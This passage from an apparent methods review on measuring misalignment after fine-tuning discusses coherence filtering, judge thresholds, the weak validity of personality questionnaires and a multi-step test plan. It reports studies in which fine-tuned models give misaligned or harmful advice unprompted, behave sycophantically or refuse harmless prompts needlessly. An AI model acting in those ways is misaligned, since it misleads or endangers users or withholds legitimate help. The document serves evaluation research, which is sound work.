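Researchers usually discard incoherent answers before calculating a misalignment rate, so the rate describes only the coherent answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and music and collected 1,200 answers. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent ones were misaligned. The usual calculation gives a rate of 5.9 percent, while dividing by all 1,200 answers gives 4.5 percent.

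The higher figure estimates how often a coherent answer is misaligned, and the lower one estimates how often a user would get an answer that is both coherent and misaligned. A model trained on noisy data could therefore have a higher misalignment rate than its control just because it gave fewer coherent answers. The filter can also exclude harmful answers, because a rambling answer may still contain dangerous advice. If a model loses coherence mainly on certain questions, the remaining answers no longer represent the whole test.

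Average coherence fell in all eight models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, with the largest drop, 26.5 percentage points, in Qwen3 8B. If studies reported the shares of misaligned, aligned, refused and incoherent answers separately, readers could calculate the misalignment rate with or without the incoherent answers.

Misalignment rates also depend on the cut-off scores and the choice of judge. Judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30, the usual limit for misalignment. Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a model trained on bad legal advice. Its misalignment rate was 26.9 percent if a score of 30 counted as aligned and 42.0 percent if it counted as misaligned. Averaging over the probabilities that the judge gave to each possible score produced 32.7 percent under either rule. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, replacing GPT-4o mini with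 GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.7 to 8.0 percent for the same answers. Dubiński and colleagues normally require a coherence score above 50, but in some experiments they set the threshold at 99. Rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

### Why researchers dispute personality questionnaires

Xing and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the rise in psychopathy they found after training Llama 3 8B on junk posts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which covers 18 models, makes the best case for such tests. Under particular prompts, larger models with assistant training gave consistent answers, and their scores on one personality test matched their scores on related tests. Prompts that changed a model's questionnaire scores also changed the social media posts it wrote.

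However, agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that either one predicts behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction expected from human psychology, which is about what chance would produce.

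Human personality traits might be the wrong categories for language models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing questions about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too much. The models answered consistently, but the average correlation between their answers and human ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models and attributed most of the apparent differences between them to response bias, such as a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

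Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than general ones. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task. Excluding the test of implicit bias, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour later in the same conversation, while broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. But for sycophancy the correlation disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, so the models may only have been staying consistent with what they had just written.

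To find out whether junk posts changed how Llama treats users, a researcher would therefore have to test that behaviour directly.

### A workable test plan

A developer who wants to know what a noisy dataset does to a model could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the original model with one trained on the noisy data and a matched control trained on clean data. A further model trained on its own answers to the same prompts would help separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of the training process.
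2. Train the noisy model and the control with at least three seeds each, and save a checkpoint after every pass. Decide before the safety tests which checkpoint to compare, for example the one with the best task accuracy.
3. Test ability and coherence first. This should include the intended task, a general test, factual accuracy and a few dozen replies to the safety prompts, read by a person. If the replies are mostly single words or gibberish, report that failure and don't interpret the safety score.
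4. Use at least two sets of harmful prompts and sample three or more answers to each, at the temperature that users will get. Measure refusals and harmfulness separately, as Wang and colleagues do in *Safety Offset Learning*. Add ordinary open-ended questions, because some models volunteer harmful advice that nobody requested.
5. Count needless refusals on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The XSTest benchmark has 250 of these.
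6. Measure diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt, and check that the varied answers still make sense.
7. Have people label a random sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The sample should include answers that the judge passed as well as ones it flagged. If the judge flags 10 percent of answers, and people find harm in 80 percent of those and in 2 percent of the rest, the corrected rate is $0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.02$, or 9.8 percent.

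With three seeds, this means testing seven models. If each model answers 440 harmful prompts three times, the refusal and harmfulness tests would need 9,240 answers, which is manageable for models of the size used in most of these studies. Human labelling will probably be the slowest part. If time is short, it makes more sense to drop some checkpoints than the control or the human check.
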